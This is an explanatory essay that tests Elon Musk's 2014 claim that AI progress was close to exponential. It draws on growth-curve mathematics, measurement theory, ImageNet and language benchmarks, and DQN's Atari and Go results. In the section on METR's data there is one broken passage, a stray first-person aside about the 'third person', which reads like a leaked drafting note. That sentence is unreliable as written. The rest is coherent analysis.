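# Has AI Progress Been Exponential? The Record Since 2010 and the Weight of Insider Claims

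## The 2014 claim and what "exponential" means

In November 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote that artificial intelligence (AI) was growing "at a pace close to exponential", and that nobody without direct exposure to groups like the company DeepMind could know how fast. AI is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as recognising objects, playing games, translating text and writing software. Researchers have measured its progress for decades, and many of their measures have climbed steeply since about 2010. In mathematics, "exponential" means growing by a constant percentage per unit of time, so one can check Musk's remark against these records, unlike a vague phrase such as "incredibly fast". Musk did not say what was growing, so the check needs some preparation.

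### The comment and its circumstances

Musk made the remark on Edge.org, a site where scientists and writers answer one another's essays. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) dismissed the fear that machines would take over and named Musk among those who had stoked it. Edge's founder, John Brockman, had asked for replies. The fullest copy of Musk's reply is in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*. In it, Musk writes about progress in "artificial general intelligence", meaning systems that could handle most of the intellectual work a person can, and excludes "narrow AI", which does one kind of task. The copy in Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* has "artificial intelligence" instead, with the same exclusion. Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, "10 years at most", and added that he was normally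 in favour of technology and had only begun raising the subject in recent months.

According to Business Insider, the comment vanished within minutes, but a Reddit user had kept a screenshot. Chuck Bednar reported that month for the news site redOrbit that Musk's representatives had confirmed the words were his. They explained that Musk had emailed the comment to Brockman, not intending it for publication, and planned a longer post on the subject. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* gives the same explanation. So the text is authentic, but because it is a private email, it would be unfair to treat each word as if Musk had weighed it for print.

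Musk did have a connection to DeepMind, a British company then known for programs that learned to play video games. He met its co-founder Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and soon invested $5 million in the company as a way to monitor it, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson (2023) in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. Late in 2013 Musk tried to raise money to stop Google from buying DeepMind, but he failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. That June he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and a second AI company, Vicarious, to "keep an eye on what's going on" and without hope of a return, as Geoff Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk*. Some years later he told Vanity Fair that the DeepMind stake had given him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", as quoted by the news site Inverse. He had seen the laboratory as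 an investor, and he no longer was one when he made the Edge comment in November 2014.

The email claims that progress is close to exponential, that only people with direct exposure can see this, and that serious danger would come by November 2019, or November 2024 at the latest. Both dates have passed. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, progress could be exponential and publicly visible, or insiders could hold real secrets about a field that is barely advancing.

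Knowing that growth is exponential also isn't enough to predict when it will reach a goal. If a quantity doubles every year, a goal a thousand times higher is about ten years away and a goal a million times higher is about twenty, so the prediction requires both the growth rate and the distance to the goal. Lanier made much the same objection in the essay Musk was answering. He was criticizing the idea that exponential gains in understanding would soon explain the brain, and he called it absurd to infer an early arrival from acceleration when nobody knows how far off the goal is. Musk's email contains no estimate of that distance.

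### Four ways to grow

A quantity *y* that grows exponentially follows the formula

*y = y₀ · e^(rt)*

where *y₀* is the starting value, *t* is time, *r* is the growth rate and *e* is about 2.718. It doubles every ln 2 / *r* units of time, or roughly 0.69 / *r*, however large or small it already is. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies instead of adding, the curve is a straight line. Nothing in the formula requires speed. Savings at 1 per cent interest grow exponentially and take about seventy years to double. It also makes no difference whether Musk meant that AI itself was growing exponentially or that its *pace* was, since the slope of an exponential curve is always *r* times its height, and the two therefore grow at the same percentage.

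Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 3, 4 grows by 100 per cent, then 50, then 33, so its curve flattens on a logarithmic axis.

Hyperbolic growth bends the other way, because the growth rate rises with the quantity. In the simplest case, where the slope is proportional to *y*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the formula reaches infinity at the end of the second year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, discusses this curve as a possible result of AI systems speeding up AI research. It adds that in finite systems, frictions typically lower the growth rate long before that point, leaving an S-shaped curve.

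The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as a rule for the slope:

*dy/dt = k · (1 − y/L) · y*

Here *L* is the ceiling and *k* the initial growth rate. The bracket reduces the growth rate as *y* rises. When *y* is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99 and the curve is effectively exponential. At 10 per cent, the growth rate is still nine tenths of *k*. At half the ceiling, it has fallen to half of *k*, and the curve reaches its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper.

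Suppose two quantities start at 1 with a growth rate that would double them every year, but one has a ceiling of 64. After three years, the unlimited one is at 8 and the limited one is at 7.2, a gap that a modest measurement error would hide. After six years, they are at 64 and 32, and the difference is obvious, but the forecast that mattered was made three years earlier.

Sandberg and colleagues show why better data or cleverer fitting rarely reveals the ceiling in time. In principle, three perfect measurements determine a logistic curve, but real measurements are noisy, and early data contain a lot of information about *k* and almost none about *L*. Worse, nobody knows that the brake has the logistic form. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves in which the brake stays off until *y* reaches half its ceiling. Such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide exactly at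 first, so even infinitely many perfect early measurements could not distinguish them.

Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to put the turning point too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, made while production kept rising. They also cite a 2020 paper that forecast about 14 million COVID-19 cases in total, when the count went on to exceed ten times that. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field's methods, a reason for this bias is that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow.

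The same problem has already come up with AI data. The research organisation METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete with 50 per cent reliability, and found exponential growth in that length since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's figures for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025 and drew a logistic curve through them. It fitted well, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025. By squared error it fitted much better than METR's exponential, though they warn that the comparison is not a fair one, since METR had fitted the logarithms of the lengths and they had fitted the lengths themselves. They also grant that data alone cannot rule out either curve. I would put it more strongly against the logistic fit than they do, if the third person allowed it: 

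an inflection point five months before the last data point is just where the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe would put one. That does not confirm the exponential, which rests on the same 15 models.

Ge and colleagues also suggest why a long exponential trend might end abruptly. In their model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the training of models to work through a problem in steps before answering. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting. Once the last has passed its turning point, growth stops. On this view, a straight line on a logarithmic axis reflects a series of inventions, and extending the line assumes that more will follow.

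### Inputs, performance and effects

"AI is growing" can refer to the inputs to AI systems, their test scores, or their effects outside the laboratory. Inputs are the easiest to count. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, doubling roughly every six months. When they include gains from more efficient algorithms, they estimate that "effective" computing grows about tenfold a year.

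How fast scores grow also depends on how they respond to inputs. If a score rises with the logarithm of computing, fourfold yearly growth in computing adds the same number of points every year, and progress is linear. If it rises with the square root, the score doubles every year. Genewein and colleagues therefore conclude that exponential growth in effective computing may bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, "or anything in-between". Effects in the world (revenue, hours of work saved, jobs lost) are tied less directly to inputs, since they also depend on prices, habits and how quickly firms adopt a tool. Musk's phrase "the pace of progress" fits performance best, but someone who had watched a laboratory hire people and buy computers might have meant inputs.

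### What kind of number

Some numbers cannot meaningfully grow exponentially because their zero or spacing is arbitrary. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Elija Perrier (2025) applies to AI a classification of scales that goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. The classification sorts scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Perrier's example is a leaderboard, which ranks model A above model B but doesn't show by how much. Any relabelling that keeps the order preserves the same information. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so one can multiply all the values by a positive number and add a constant. A ratio scale, such as length, energy use or training time, has a true zero, so one can only multiply by a positive number.

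When a liquid warms from 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius in two hours, its reading doubles every hour only because Celsius puts zero at the freezing point of water. The same temperatures are 50, 68 and 104 in Fahrenheit and about 283, 293 and 313 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. On all three scales, the second rise is twice the first. An interval scale can therefore support the statement that progress is speeding up, but not the statement that the quantity itself doubles. An ordinal scale can't support either statement, because replacing every score with its logarithm preserves the order but turns an exponential into a straight line. On a ratio scale, "exponential" has a fixed meaning, because a change of units, such as from metres to feet, changes *y₀* but not *r*.

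The same test results can be expressed on several scales. Suppose an AI system attempts the same set of tasks every year, and its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double each year, from 1:8 to 8:1. The last column gives the log-odds, here the base-2 logarithm of the odds.

| Year | Odds | Success rate | Gain in percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
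| 0 | 1:8 | 11.1% | – | −3 |
| 1 | 1:4 | 20.0% | 8.9 | −2 |
| 2 | 1:2 | 33.3% | 13.3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1:1 | 50.0% | 16.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 2:1 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 4:1 | 80.0% | 13.3 | 2 |
| 6 | 8:1 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 3 |

The success rate follows an S-curve, the odds grow exponentially, and the log-odds rise in a straight line. Anyone who watched only the success rate would report acceleration up to year 3 and a slowdown after year 4, although the odds doubled every year. All three columns describe the same performance correctly. Odds have a true zero, meaning no chance of success, so it makes sense to say that they doubled, but this describes only the odds of success on these particular tasks.

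### The missing unit

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, built a general argument on this difficulty in August 2026. Inferring capability from a test score takes two steps, first from the score to the trait that the test samples, and then from that trait to what people care about. Loose links are good enough for a ranking. If one pupil outscores another in a maths test, the first is probably better at maths. Saying how much better, or how many times better, requires links that hold almost as reliably as a law of nature, and those are rare. A runner who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast, but footballing ability is not proportional to sprinting speed, even though speed is measured on a ratio scale.

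Lewis holds that AI capability, like footballing ability, has no agreed unit. If two pupils score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test, the first is 1.5 times as good by score and 2.25 times as good by odds (3:2 against 2:3), but neither figure measures how many times better the first pupil is at mathematics. If Lewis is right about the unit, neither "AI capability is growing exponentially" nor its denial has a settled truth value. Lewis does not conclude that comparisons of size are hopeless. People can often judge that one gap is larger than another without putting a figure on either, as they do when comparing how democratic countries are.

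*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) correctly points out that many measurement scales rest on consensus rather than some ground truth, but agreeing on a unit does not make multiples of capability meaningful. People chose the length of the metre, but the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths in any unit. Nobody has found a comparable operation for adding up capability. Perrier notes that even ranking systems may not be possible, since one may beat another on some tasks and lose on others. The meaning of a higher score also depends on the theory behind the test. *Position* (2025) distinguishes several accounts, from average performance to mastery of specified skills, and warns that their results are not directly comparable.

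*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead builds in a zero from the start. It proposes scales of task difficulty on which zero means that a task makes no demand, so that ratios are meaningful. This seems like the right aim for measuring growth rates. In practice, however, annotators place each task on one of a few levels from 0 to 5, which ranks the tasks, but treating level 4 as twice level 2 is still the designers' decision.

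*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats growth in one quantity as growth in capability in general, and nothing in its calculation justifies that step. It starts from a trend that doubles every seven months, the same figure that METR reported for task length. Doubling every seven months does mean growth of about 3.3 times a year, but the paper concludes that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than the 2023 model GPT-4 by 2030.

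The better reply to Lewis is to measure things that matter in their own right instead of capability in general. Employers pay for working time by the hour, and an hour is twice half an hour whatever one thinks about intelligence. Money also has a true zero, so if a company's income from AI doubles every year, that income is growing exponentially. Lewis accepts much of this and rates economic measures as the least bad because they come closest to what people want to know.

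These measures have problems too. Subsidies and fashion can inflate revenue, and a system that can finish an eight-hour task may still be unable to do a day's work. Economic measures also disagree with one another. Lewis observes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect. Still, we can test whether any quantity with a true zero has grown exponentially by calculating its percentage growth in successive periods and checking whether it stays roughly constant. Musk's claim can be tested this way once someone specifies the quantity, but the tested claim is then narrower than the one he made about general intelligence.

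## Image and language benchmarks, 2010 to 2019

The best-known record of AI progress in the 2010s comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest in naming what a photograph shows, which ran from 2010 to 2017. The photographs came from ImageNet, a database of about 14 million labelled pictures. The contest is useful for checking Musk's claim because all the teams in a given year faced the same hidden test, and because five of the eight contests had taken place by the time he wrote his email.

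### The contest and its winners

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the organisers' own account of the competition. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including "abacus" and more than a hundred breeds of dog. The programs then classified at least 100,000 new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. Each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several things, so a program could make five guesses. The *top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5 per cent.

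The table gives the winning error for each year. The first five figures come from Russakovsky and colleagues, the 2015 figure from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the last two from slides on the ImageNet website. The other columns are calculated from the error.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Accuracy (%) | Odds of being right | Fall in error | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
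| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | 71.8 | 2.5 | – | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 74.2 | 2.9 | 9% | 13% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 83.6 | 5.1 | 36% | 77% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 88.3 | 7.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 93.3 | 13.9 | 43% | 85% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 96.43 | 27.0 | 47% | 94% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 97.01 | 32.4 | 16% | 20% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 97.75 | 43.4 | 25% | 34% |

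Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the 2012 winner. It was a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, and it learned from the training photographs which visual features to look for. The other teams relied on features designed by hand. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only entry that year to use deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and nobody had entered such a network in 2010 or 2011.

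The runner-up in 2012, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The two years aren't exactly comparable, since the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds. Still, all of the year's progress came from one team out of six, and without its network, AlexNet, the field would have appeared to stall. Other teams quickly adopted its method. Of the 36 that entered in 2014, almost all used the same family of networks. Ge and colleagues had this kind of history in mind when they described a long trend as a series of inventions.

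### One series, three shapes

Gains in accuracy appear to be slowing. Accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, 5.0 in 2014 and only 0.7 in 2017. This slowdown was almost unavoidable, because a program that is right 97 per cent of the time can improve by at most three points.

The error looks more like a steady percentage decline. It fell from 28.2 to 2.25 per cent, an average drop of 30 per cent a year, halving about every 23 months.

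The odds of a correct answer appear to have grown exponentially. They rose seventeenfold in seven years, an average of 50 per cent a year, and doubled about every 20 months. This isn't independent support for the previous finding, because when errors are rare, the odds almost equal one divided by the error rate. A steady percentage fall in the error rate therefore more or less guarantees exponential growth in the odds.

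Yearly growth in the odds also varied widely around the averages, from 13 to 94 per cent. The odds grew slowly at first, then by about 75 per cent a year from 2011 to 2015 and about 27 per cent a year over the next two years. Chance in the choice of test photographs can't explain such differences. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 99.9 per cent confidence interval of 6.40 to 6.92 per cent for the 2014 winner's error, which is far narrower than the gap between most years. A single exponential therefore describes the growth only loosely.

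Progress more likely slowed after 2015 because that year was exceptional than because faulty labels made the last few errors impossible to remove. It slowed too on the contest's second task, in which programs also had to mark where the object was, even though that task had more room for improvement. The organisers' slides in *ILSVRC2017 overview*, by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), show that error on this task fell from 25 to 9 per cent in 2015, then to 7.7 per cent in 2016 and 6.2 per cent in 2017.

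In November 2014, "close to exponential" was a fair description of this curve. The odds had grown by 69 per cent a year since 2011, with no sign of slowing. Anyone could see this without inside knowledge, because Russakovsky and colleagues had published the results for all five years that September.

### The human comparison

The figure of about 5 per cent for human error in the contest comes from one person in an experiment by Russakovsky and colleagues. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives it as the error of a trained human and notes that ResNet was the first program to beat it. Many accounts of the contest likewise say that machines overtook people in 2015.

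Two annotators used a web page that showed each test photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. The first practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 at an average of about one a minute and got 5.1 per cent wrong, against 6.8 per cent for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The second practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong, against GoogLeNet's 5.8 per cent. GoogLeNet therefore did a little worse than the first annotator but made about half as many errors as the second. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same photographs, and they were both wrong on 2.4 per cent of these.

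The human annotators and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. Of the first annotator's errors, 37 per cent came from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24 per cent came from not knowing that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds, but it missed small or thin objects and had trouble with colour-filtered photographs. The 5.1 per cent human error rate therefore reflects the annotator's memory of the categories as well as their eyesight.

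Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison more thoroughly, over a year and with five trained people. They first gave 40,000 photographs every label that applied, so that nobody lost marks for naming the "wrong" one of two visible objects. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the 590 object categories, people were still 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model. The date when machines matched people therefore shifts by about five years depending on which people are tested and how answers are scored, although the decline in machine error is the same either way.

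### Wrong labels

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found five with a wrong label, or 0.3 per cent. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the validation set, which comes from the same pool as the test set but has public labels. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels incorrect. Roughly 8 per cent of the photographs show something from the 1,000 categories but not the labelled thing, and another 3.8 per cent show nothing from any category. A third of the photographs show things from several categories. The seven annotators weren't wildlife experts, as Volkov and colleagues point out, so the exact share of wrong labels is debatable, but it is clearly far above 0.3 per cent.

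Two things help explain how a program could reach an error of 2.25 per cent on a test with this many bad labels. It has five guesses, one of which may match a label that is wrong but plausible. *Are we done with ImageNet?*, by Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), shows that models also learned which of several correct answers the labellers tended to record. Photographs with the label "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that recognised everything and named one of the visible things at random would match the label about 30 per cent of the time. Noisy Student, a leading model, matched it 71 per cent of the time with its first guess.

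Beyer and colleagues tested how much of the measured progress was of this kind. They collected candidate labels from a set of models, asked five people to judge each candidate, and rescored old and new models, counting any acceptable label as correct. A gain of one percentage point on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. The best models agreed with the new labels 90.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the original labels did (90.0 per cent).

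Conclusions can depend on the scale, as discussed in the previous section, so we can check this one using percentage changes in error. From AlexNet to the larger ResNet, a period that includes most of the contest years, the error of the first guess fell by 50 per cent on the original labels and by 59 per cent on the new ones. From ResNet to Noisy Student, it fell by 47 per cent and 38 per cent respectively. The early gains were therefore, if anything, larger than the official figures suggest, and the later ones were smaller but still substantial.

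Bad labels can also hide progress. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining "mistake" of a few top models by hand and found that nearly half were not mistakes. But another 40 per cent were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, so the models still had room to improve.

### A fresh test set

Thousands of researchers had tuned their models against the same photographs for years, and many suspected that the models had adapted to those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by assembling 10,000 new photographs, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, uploads from a similar period and the same instructions to paid online workers.

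Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. The best model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 per cent on its first guess and from 96 to 90 per cent when allowed five guesses. Recht and colleagues equate the second drop with about five years of progress, since the 2013 contest winner had already reached 89 per cent on the old test.

Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had just fitted their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the photographs that the most workers had recognised as belonging to their category, accuracy rose to about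 2 points above the original level.

Much of the extra difficulty came from how the new photographs were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new photographs by the share of workers who accepted the label, but with only about ten workers per photograph, that share was noisy, and some of the new photographs looked clear only by luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to searching for coins that always land heads by keeping any that do so ten times in a row, which can let in fair coins. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph and corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

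Between AlexNet and the best model that Recht and colleagues tested in the replication, the odds of a correct first guess rose 3.7-fold on the old photographs and 3.3-fold on the new ones. The choice of photographs greatly affects measured accuracy but barely affects the growth in the odds. Recht and colleagues also found that the relation between old and new accuracies was closest to a straight line on a probit scale, which treats percentages much as log-odds do. These findings are a good reason to use odds rather than raw accuracy when describing a trend, but they don't show whether the trend is exponential.

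### Language tests and saturation

Language models went through the same process in much less time. In April 2018 Wang, Singh and colleagues released *GLUE*, a collection of nine tests of English, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable. That October Google's BERT, a network that first learned from a large body of text and then adapted to each test, averaged 80.5. People with brief training scored 87.1, and by July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE's release, the best system scored 88.4.

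Some of the same researchers had by then prepared a harder collection, *SuperGLUE* (2019), with eight tests and a human score of 89.8. Their best BERT-based system scored 71.5. Google's T5 reached 88.9 within half a year, but passing the human score took more than a year longer, until Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 in January 2021. These scores can't be converted to odds as ImageNet's error can, because they average several measures, some of which aren't shares of correct answers.

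In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela and colleagues compared benchmark histories and found that matching human scores used to take decades but by then routinely took a few years. They did not take this as proof of human-level ability, because the same models failed on simple examples that people wrote to fool them. They proposed that people keep writing such examples, so that the test would get harder as the models improved.

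Shorter benchmark lifetimes are weak evidence that progress is accelerating. How long a benchmark lasts depends on how fast systems improve and on how far below the human score they start, and the designers choose that starting gap. SuperGLUE began with a gap of 18 points, and its designers could have made the test last longer by picking harder questions. The missing unit that Lewis described also makes it impossible to check whether successive gaps were equally large.

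*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. A large share of them quickly approached saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. Many others never came into wide use. Scores often improved in unforeseen bursts, as they did on ImageNet in 2012. Progress across the whole field can therefore look smooth even when progress on individual benchmarks is uneven.

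Benchmarks have since become saturated even faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* shows that the best result on SWE-bench, a 2023 test in which systems repair faults in real software, rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent in about a year. By the end of 2026, many tests that were hard in 2025 no longer separate the best models. The warning about starting distances applies here too, though it is a weaker objection when designers have tried to write the hardest questions they can.

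### Where the gains disappeared

ImageNet's gains survived a new test set. In some other areas, reported gains largely vanished when somebody checked them.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They tried to reproduce the results of 18 new neural network methods from leading conferences and succeeded, with reasonable effort, for seven. Six of the seven often did worse than well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers had bought. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method that used no neural network.

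Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found a similar problem in metric learning, where a network learns to place similar pictures close together so that a computer can search for them. Papers from the previous four years often reported more than double the accuracy of methods a decade old. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* traces much of this to unfair comparisons. Some researchers had used a stronger network for their new method than the old method had used, and some had tuned their settings on the test data. When every method had the same network and tuning, the improvement over the years was "marginal at best".

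The published results in both fields would have made a convincing upward curve, but the comparisons were unreliable because researchers put more effort into their own method than into the baseline they wanted to beat. The ImageNet contest gave them less opportunity for this, since each team tuned its own entry and the organisers scored all entries on labels that no team had seen. Neither recommender systems nor ImageNet is necessarily typical of AI. Still, a rising curve built from results that researchers report about their own methods deserves less trust than a similar curve from a contest with a hidden test.

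## Atari and Go: what observers of DeepMind could see

Someone with access to DeepMind in November 2014 would have known of two projects that bear on Musk's email. One was a program that learned to play Atari video games. The company had described it publicly a year earlier and had since extended it. The other was a neural network for the board game Go, which researchers at DeepMind, Google and the University of Toronto described in a paper the month after the email. Musk mentioned neither project, so one can only consider what a well-placed observer could have inferred from them.

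### Learning Atari from the screen

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a neural network on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the early 1980s. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The network, called DQN, received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each possible joystick action, it estimated the future score, a number called *Q*. The program usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chose one at random so that it kept finding new possibilities.

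To improve an estimate, the program compared it with a target that it could calculate one step later:

*target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)*

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next screen, and *max* picks the best action *a′* available there. The factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A move that leads to a promising position gains value even if the points come much later. Learning from successive screens is unstable because they look almost alike, so the program stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them.

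DeepMind gave the network no information about what a ball or an enemy was. Its design and settings were the same for all seven games, except that the program used every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's blinking lasers were invisible at the usual interval.

The human score in the table is an expert player's median after about two hours of practice on each game. In the last column, 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the human score.

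| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning program | DQN | Human | DQN as % of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

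DQN beat the earlier learning programs on every game, often by a wide margin. It beat the human on three games and was far behind on three others, which Mnih and colleagues said required long-term strategies. They generously described its 53 per cent on Beam Rider as "close to human performance".

In February 2015 *Nature* published a larger version of the Atari study. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that the system beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's level on over half of the 49. It still failed completely at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb, jump and fetch a key before scoring anything. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) dates the results on dozens of games to 2014. So when Musk wrote his email, an insider could have known of these results, while the public knew of seven games.

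The hard games took several more years. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a system succeeded on 57 games in 2020 by using a controller that adjusted how it learned in each one. Progress on the typical game was faster. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage noted in March 2016 that the median score across games was by then well above the human level and the mean was around 600 per cent of it. The mean is not very informative, because a few games like Breakout, where a program can score many times what a person does, pull it up.

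DQN was an important result, but an observer in 2014 couldn't use it to calculate a growth rate or tell exponential progress from linear. The record covered about a year, and points in Breakout aren't comparable to points in Seaquest.

### Elo ratings

Go offers a better measure, because players and programs have ratings. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns the difference *D* between two ratings into the stronger player's chance of winning:

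*P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))*

With a lead of 200 points, the stronger player wins about 76 per cent of games. The odds of winning, *P*/(1 − *P*), equal 10^(*D*/400), so each 400 points multiply the odds by ten and each 120 points double them. If a program gains a steady *g* Elo points every year, its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by a factor of 10^(*g*/400) a year.

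Such an exponential can be slow, as it was in chess. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. At that rate, a program's odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third each year and double every 29 months.

People have described this record as both linear and exponential. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, cited the steady rise in chess Elo as evidence that exponential growth in computing can bring less-than-exponential growth in performance. Some readers objected that linear gains in Elo should count as exponential gains in quality. Both sides had the arithmetic right, because each equal gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, though those odds only measure success at chess.

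### Go before neural networks

Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and replies and score the positions they reach. This approach failed at Go for decades. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, go* that a Go player can have more than 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 40 in chess, and that the value of a Go position depends on all the stones together and is very hard to put into a formula.

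Progress came from *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone introduced in 2006 and that avoids scoring positions. The program plays out many games from the current position, with random moves on both sides. If it wins 73 per cent of the random games that start with move A and 54 per cent of those that start with move B, then A looks better. The program runs more of its later simulations on the promising moves, so it searches them more deeply.

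In 2009 the program Fuego, from the University of Alberta, beat a top professional on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full 19-by-19 board, Crazy Stone later beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start, and in July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues rated the best programs as strong amateurs. Grace estimated that the head start programs needed shrank by about one stone a year over three decades.

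### The networks of December 2014

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the kind of network that had won the ImageNet contest to predict the next move in Go, using 27 million positions from human games. It predicted 55 per cent of expert moves correctly, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for some of the strongest existing programs. It won 97 per cent of games against GnuGo, a traditional program, by playing the move it rated most likely, without looking ahead.

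Larger networks played much better. A three-layer network predicted 37.5 per cent of moves and won 3.4 per cent of its games against GnuGo, while a twelve-layer network predicted 55.2 per cent and won 97.2 per cent. An 18-percentage-point gain in prediction came with a thousandfold increase in the odds of winning, or about 1,200 Elo points. Anyone who saw those figures had good reason to expect still larger networks to do better, and Maddison and colleagues noted that theirs was still too small to make full use of the training data.

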